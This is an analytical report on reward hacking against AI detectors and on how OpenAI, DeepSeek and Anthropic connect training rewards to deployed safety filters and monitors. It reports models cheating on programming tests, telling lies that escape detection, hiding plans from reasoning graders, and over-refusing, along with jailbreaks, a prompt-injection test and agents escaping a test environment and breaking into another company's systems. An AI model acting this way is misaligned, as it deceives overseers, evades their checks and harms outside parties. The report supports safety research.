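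| Average length in tokens | 142 | 341 | 184 | 157 |
| Cheating on programming tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 32.3% | 18.4% |

The Auditor prevented most of the increase in all three failures without making the models less useful. On programming, for example, the model solved 38.4% of the held-out problems, compared with 37.1% under the ordinary reward. But it still cheated nearly five times as often as before reinforcement learning. The Auditor may have missed these cases or flagged them without lowering the reward enough.

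The evidence on the Auditor's accuracy is less clear. Beigi and colleagues report that it wrongly flagged 4.4% to 6.8% of genuine answers and missed 5.2% to 8.6% of exploitative ones. Any detector with these error rates would score at least 0.85 on the usual ranking measure, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The Auditor's reported average is 0.82, so the figures must come from different sets of answers. The 500 genuine answers in the test set also came from the same collection as the Auditor's positive training examples, while optimised models wrote the exploitative ones, so the Auditor might partly be recognising where an answer came from.

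An Auditor trained on one failure didn't always detect another. The ranking score was 0.75 to 0.77 for transfer between sycophancy and excessive length, close to the results within each task, but only 0.55 to 0.62 for transfer between either of these and cheating on programming tests. This is a reason to be cautious about applying any of these results to a different kind of failure.

### How much carries over to content moderation

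None of these experiments measures a guard model's recall before and after training with its verdicts as the reward. Ward and colleagues come closest, because their figures give a monitor's recall at both points, but their monitor looked for cheating and had a deliberate blind spot. Welbl and colleagues studied a kind of content that moderators handle, but they used classifiers for filtering and steering rather than as a reward.

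Cundy and Gleave applied the lie detector to the activations of the original Llama model as it processed each answer, not to those of the model in training. Like a guard model, the detector therefore scored finished text and stayed fixed during training. They found that training can make the threshold useless while the ranking keeps some value, which could well apply to moderation too.

The recall needed for honest behaviour is less likely to carry over. Some guard models, including Llama Guard 3, would not reach it. But the TARS models became safer even though their safety reward came from OpenAI's Moderation API, which had very low recall in another test. Training against a detector with low recall doesn't always lead a model to evade it. The outcome also depends on what reward safe answers earn.

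In the lie-detector experiments, an undetected lie received twice the reward of a truthful answer. A reward based only on a moderation verdict offers no such bonus, and the Qwen chatbot trained on one learned to refuse instead. Adding helpfulness to the reward can bring the bonus back, so the results on deception and cheating are most relevant to the mixed rewards that developers use to prevent over-refusal. The two outside judges of Qwen's hybrid model disagreed, which is consistent with this concern but doesn't confirm it.

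The KL penalty may also be less protective in content moderation. It kept models honest when they started out honest, but the Qwen chatbot gave many unsafe answers before training, so keeping it close to that starting point would preserve much of its unsafe behaviour.

To measure a guard model's recall directly, people would have to label large random samples of answers from before and after training, including answers that the guard model passed. If 2% of the trained model's answers were unsafe, a sample of 5,000 would contain about 100 unsafe ones. A measured recall of 50% would then have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a fall from 90% but too large to detect a fall of a few points. Using other detectors to pick out likely unsafe answers to label would reduce the work, but it would overstate recall if those detectors missed the same unsafe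 answers as the guard model.

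## What developers report about deployed systems

Most of what outsiders know about the detectors and rewards behind large commercial chatbots comes from the companies that run them. OpenAI, DeepSeek and Anthropic each train their models to answer safely and run a separate check on the output. It is harder to tell how much the training and the check have in common.

### OpenAI's Safety Reasoner

OpenAI's internal moderation model, Safety Reasoner, and its publicly downloadable version, gpt-oss-safeguard, both apply a policy that they receive as input. OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner with reinforcement learning, rewarding it when its verdicts matched those of human experts. As in Meta's experiments, the moderator was the model being trained.

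In some areas, OpenAI's Safety Reasoner reviews only what small, high-recall classifiers flag. It sometimes does this after the user has received the answer, which avoids a delay but still lets OpenAI intervene. When OpenAI launches a new model, it often applies stricter policies at first and adjusts them as it learns more about the risks. In that period the filter may block answers that the model's training allowed, so OpenAI doesn't always want the filter and the training to follow exactly the same rules.

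Safety Reasoner can catch only the unsafe content that the small classifiers send it. Suppose 100,000 answers include 100 unsafe ones, and a small classifier has 98% recall and a 5% false positive rate. It sends 98 unsafe answers and 4,995 safe ones to Safety Reasoner, the slower model. If Safety Reasoner flags 90% of these unsafe answers and 2% of the safe ones, the system blocks about 88 unsafe answers and 100 safe ones. Safety Reasoner reads only 5% of the traffic, and precision rises from 2% to 47%. But overall recall is 88%, lower than that of either model.

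The system blocks an answer only if both models flag it. If developers reused either model as a training signal for a chatbot, the remaining unsafe answers would tend to be ones that model misses, and the system would let them through even if the other model could flag them. A second detector in such a sequence is an independent check only if it also reviews a sample of what the first one passes.

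OpenAI trains its main reasoning models on its safety policies using a method it calls deliberative alignment. In its announcement of gpt-oss-safeguard, it doesn't say whether Safety Reasoner also scores these models' answers during training. For GPT-5, a safety reward model scored answers during safe-completion training, and Safety Reasoner is one of the safeguards on the deployed system. Both judge text against detailed policies, so OpenAI could easily use the same labels or even the same model for both, but its descriptions don't establish whether it does.

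### The accuracy of the open version

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compares these two open models with Safety Reasoner, GPT-5 Thinking and the gpt-oss chatbots from which OpenAI made them. In the first test, a model judges each text under several policies at once, and its answer is correct only if every verdict is right. The other two tests measure F1 scores on public benchmarks.

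| Model | All policies correct | OpenAI's 2022 moderation benchmark | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8 | 81.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (120B) | 46.3% | 82.9 | 79.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | 43.6% | 82.9 | 79.9 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 43.2% | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| gpt-oss (120B) | 32.5% | 80.4 | 76.7 |
| gpt-oss (20B) | 32.1% | 78.7 | 75.9 |

The percentages in the first column look low because a model has to get every policy right for a case to count as correct. If there were ten policies and errors were independent, a model that was right 92.6% of the time on each policy would get all ten right in 46.3% of cases. OpenAI doesn't give the actual number of policies. The differences within the column are more informative. Training on policy labels improved the gpt-oss models by 11 to 14 points.

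OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. On ToxicChat, Qwen3Guard scored slightly higher than Safety Reasoner in loose mode but far lower in strict mode, so a dedicated classifier may lose its advantage when its built-in rules don't fit the task.

OpenAI also tested gpt-oss-safeguard as a chatbot, a use it advises against. On a benchmark of difficult, realistic conversations, both sizes gave safe answers less often than the original gpt-oss models in nine of eleven categories. For prompts expressing an intention to self-harm, the larger model's share of safe answers fell from 95.0% to 86.4%. OpenAI describes the results as generally on par, and many of the differences are small. But learning to apply a policy to other people's text did not make the models' own answers safer overall, so developers who use the same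 policy for classifying text and for answering users still have to train for each.

The open models also became easier to manipulate after moderation training. In one test, a system message told the model not to output "access granted" unless a secret condition was met, and a user message was written to make it do so anyway. The larger model resisted 72.8% of the time, down from 78.0% before the training, and the smaller one resisted 51.2% of the time, down from 63.9%. The test covered chat, not moderation. If moderation has the same weakness, a text could contain instructions that change the model's verdict on it, and a chatbot rewarded by that verdict could learn to write such instructions.

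### DeepSeek-R1's two safety systems

DeepSeek has published figures for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from January 2025, that allow a rough estimate of what its filter added to safety training. The figures may not apply to the company's current models.

For the training signal, DeepSeek used answers to 106,000 prompts, each labelled safe or unsafe under its safety guidelines. It trained a safety reward model to classify these answers one at a time, not in pairs. In everything but name this is a moderation classifier, and a single threshold for all prompts would make sense for it. (DeepSeek's account is not entirely consistent, because it elsewhere describes the harmlessness reward model as trained on ranked answers.)

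In DeepSeek's training, each general prompt belonged to either a safety set or a helpfulness set, and the set determined the reward, much as in TARS. DeepSeek used reward models for preferences only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of its final reinforcement learning stage, because it found that training on them for longer could lead to reward hacking.

DeepSeek's deployed R1 has a separate risk control system that replaces some responses with automatic refusals. DeepSeek tested R1 with and without this system on 1,120 questions in Chinese and English, covering 28 kinds of risk. It then combined the questions with jailbreaks, instructions written to get past a model's safety training. GPT-4o judged the responses, and in a sample its verdicts agreed with people's more than 95% of the time. The last column shows the remaining responses, which were neither unsafe nor refusals.

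| Questions | System | Unsafe | Refused | Safe answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | R1 alone | 25.2% | 5.6% | 69.2% |
| Original | R1 with risk control | 8.5% | 27.3% | 64.2% |
| With jailbreaks | R1 alone | 85.9% | 1.9% | 12.2% |
| With jailbreaks | R1 with risk control | 4.3% | 87.3% | 8.4% |

On its own, R1 refused few of the original questions, so its safety training did not cause the mass refusals seen in Qwen's guard-only chatbot. But that training left a quarter of the answers unsafe and gave little protection against jailbreaks.

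We can also estimate the risk control system's recall from the table if we assume that the system only turned answers into refusals. On the original questions, it removed 16.7 of the 25.2 percentage points of unsafe answers, a recall of 66%, and 5.0 of the 69.2 percentage points of safe answers, a false positive rate of 7%. With jailbreaks, its recall was 95% and its false positive rate was 31%. The system may have recognised the jailbreak instructions easily and refused many of these requests regardless of R1's answer. These estimates are rough because R1 may also have answered differently in the two runs.

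On the original questions, estimated recall is 77% for illegal and criminal behaviour but only 54% for discrimination. These figures describe how well a filter works on the answers of a model that has already had safety training, unlike a score on a fixed benchmark. They don't show whether that training made the answers harder to filter. Finding out would require running the same test on R1 before its safety training.

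DeepSeek's safety reward covered both R1's written reasoning and its final answer, while the helpfulness reward covered only the answer. The reasoning still seems to have been less safe than the answer. Without the risk control system, R1 scored 58.0 for safety on HarmBench when its reasoning was hidden and 35.0 when it was shown. DeepSeek attributes R1's weak results on this benchmark largely to copyright questions, such as requests for song lyrics, so the difference may not reflect dangerous content.

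Anyone can download R1 and run it without the risk control system. DeepSeek advises developers who do so to add a comparable safeguard.

### Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

Anthropic trains its chatbot, Claude, to refuse harmful requests, such as for help producing biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced classifiers as a further layer of protection, designed to stop jailbreaks that work across many requests. The first prototype refused too many harmless requests and was expensive to run. An updated version increased refusals by 0.38% and moderately increased computing costs.

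Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* and Cunningham and colleagues' *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describe a successor that takes less compute to run. The previous system examined outputs in isolation. The new classifiers read each response together with the conversation that led to it, so they can recognise harmful answers that look harmless out of context. As at OpenAI, lightweight classifiers screen all traffic and send only suspicious exchanges to classifiers that use more compute. The system also includes linear probes, simple classifiers that read a neural network's internal activations.

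According to Cunningham and colleagues, the system uses one fortieth as much compute as a baseline classifier that reads the whole exchange, and refuses 0.05% of production traffic. If nearly all of that traffic is harmless, the false positive rate is at most about 0.05%, even if every refusal was a mistake. Guard models have much higher false positive rates on public benchmarks, but those benchmarks contain many more difficult cases. The refusal rate does not measure recall.

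Linear probes are harder to keep separate from training. If a probe reads the activations of the chatbot it protects, any further training of that chatbot changes the probe's input. The probe's accuracy could fall even if developers never used its score as a reward, so they would need to retest it after each update. A classifier that reads only text doesn't have this problem, although the chatbot can still produce kinds of answers that are new to it.

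Anthropic may or may not use the classifiers' scores or training data to train Claude, and running them as an extra layer doesn't settle this. The classifiers share part of their name with Claude's Constitution, Anthropic's published principles for the chatbot, but that doesn't show that Claude's training uses the same labels. Anthropic acknowledges that it may train Claude with additional guidelines and human preference labels that it doesn't publish. It plans to check a representative sample of training data and rewards for egregious conflicts with the Constitution, and to describe the process in its Risk Reports. This check could reveal rewards that contradict the published principles, but a reward taken from a moderation classifier might pass because it fully agrees with them.

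### Reserving the chain of thought for detection

OpenAI has also proposed keeping part of the model's output away from the reward. On 28 September 2026 it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, initial guidelines for the evidence developers should have before continuing a large reinforcement learning run. The Indian Express, in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, reports that under one guideline, automated graders should not see the chain of thought, the model's written reasoning, so that models don't learn to evade the monitors that read it.

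The earlier bomb example shows why hiding the reasoning from the grader could help. A disguised unsafe answer that fooled the grader scored 4, and a refusal scored 2. Suppose the model also writes in its reasoning that it plans to disguise the answer. If the grader sees this and subtracts 5, the score falls to −1. The model could still score 4 by giving the same answer without writing down the plan, so training would favour hiding it. If the grader never sees the reasoning, the answer scores 4 either way and the model gains nothing by hiding the plan. The reward is still wrong, but a monitor that reads the reasoning has a better chance of detecting the plan.

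This protects the reasoning only from direct pressure. The same network produces the reasoning and the answer, so rewarding the answer can also change the reasoning. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that reinforcement learning at the scale then in use did not meaningfully reduce how well monitors could predict a model's behaviour, and that models which reason for longer tend to be easier to monitor. But OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes that more capable models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning. It measures how much models can do without written reasoning and how well they can control what they write in it, though both are imperfect proxies for monitorability. Better base models and some changes in architecture increased the first ability, while reinforcement learning and training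 on model-generated data could increase the second.

According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI's classifiers read the model's activations at every token and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the available reasoning and the model's actions. This adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the activity being monitored. The monitors look for behaviour such as unauthorised access and data theft, rather than text that breaks a content policy.

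OpenAI's new monitors have shown promising but limited results. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a replay of the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the replay, the monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the break-in. This is a weak test of how well they would detect something new, because OpenAI knew about the incident when it expanded the monitoring. In a live case in September, the monitors flagged a model's unauthorised internet access within 15 minutes. Neither case shows how much the chain of thought contributed to detection, since the monitors also read activations and actions.

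OpenAI put no direct pressure on gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning during training. As a result, the reasoning can contain invented content, including rules that are not in the policy the model was asked to apply. Meta's researchers instead rewarded their moderator for applying the policy correctly in its reasoning. That can improve the explanations, but it makes them less useful as independent evidence of how the moderator reached its verdict.

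### How much the systems share

Only OpenAI's arrangement clearly involves reuse, specifically of written policies. The Qwen Team used Qwen3Guard to supply both verdicts and rewards, but the table omits it because the chatbot trained this way was experimental.

| Developer | Safety signal in training | Check in service | Confirmed overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Policies taught directly, with a safety reward model for GPT-5 | Small classifiers and Safety Reasoner | Written policies |
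| DeepSeek (R1) | Safety reward model and labelled answers | Risk control system | None |
| Anthropic | Training to refuse, partly under unpublished guidelines | Constitutional classifiers | None |

A developer with "None" in the last column may still use connected systems, since two differently named models could share labels, or one could have labelled the other's training data. A developer could also reserve the chain of thought for monitoring and still use one model both to grade answers and to monitor reasoning. That model's errors in the two roles might be correlated, but as a monitor it would have evidence that the reward had not directly shaped.

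Developers' published rates also omit much of what outsiders would need to judge a filter. OpenAI's figure of 16% of computing power spent on safety reasoning in some launches and Anthropic's 0.05% refusal rate measure overhead and inconvenience, not how much unsafe content gets through. Tests of a finished product also usually can't separate the model's effect from the filter's. OpenAI's o1 refused 50.4% of DeepSeek's original questions, and DeepSeek could only presume that a strict filter was responsible. When developers publish results with and without the filter, as DeepSeek did for its own model, outsiders can at least roughly estimate the filter's recall.

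A guideline also doesn't show whether developers followed it in a particular training run. OpenAI presents its rule about graders as part of an evolving set of practices that covers reinforcement learning but not deployment. Someone with access to the training code and data would have to check whether a given model's graders ever saw its reasoning.

Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November 2026. Depending on their task, they can receive source code, training data and versions of a model saved during training. One assessor, Apollo Research, will examine whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers' safeguards and whether the reasoning behind such an attempt would be detectable.

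The agreement lets OpenAI ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Apollo is asking about models that covertly work against their developers, so its reports may not show whether OpenAI also uses its content filters to supply rewards.
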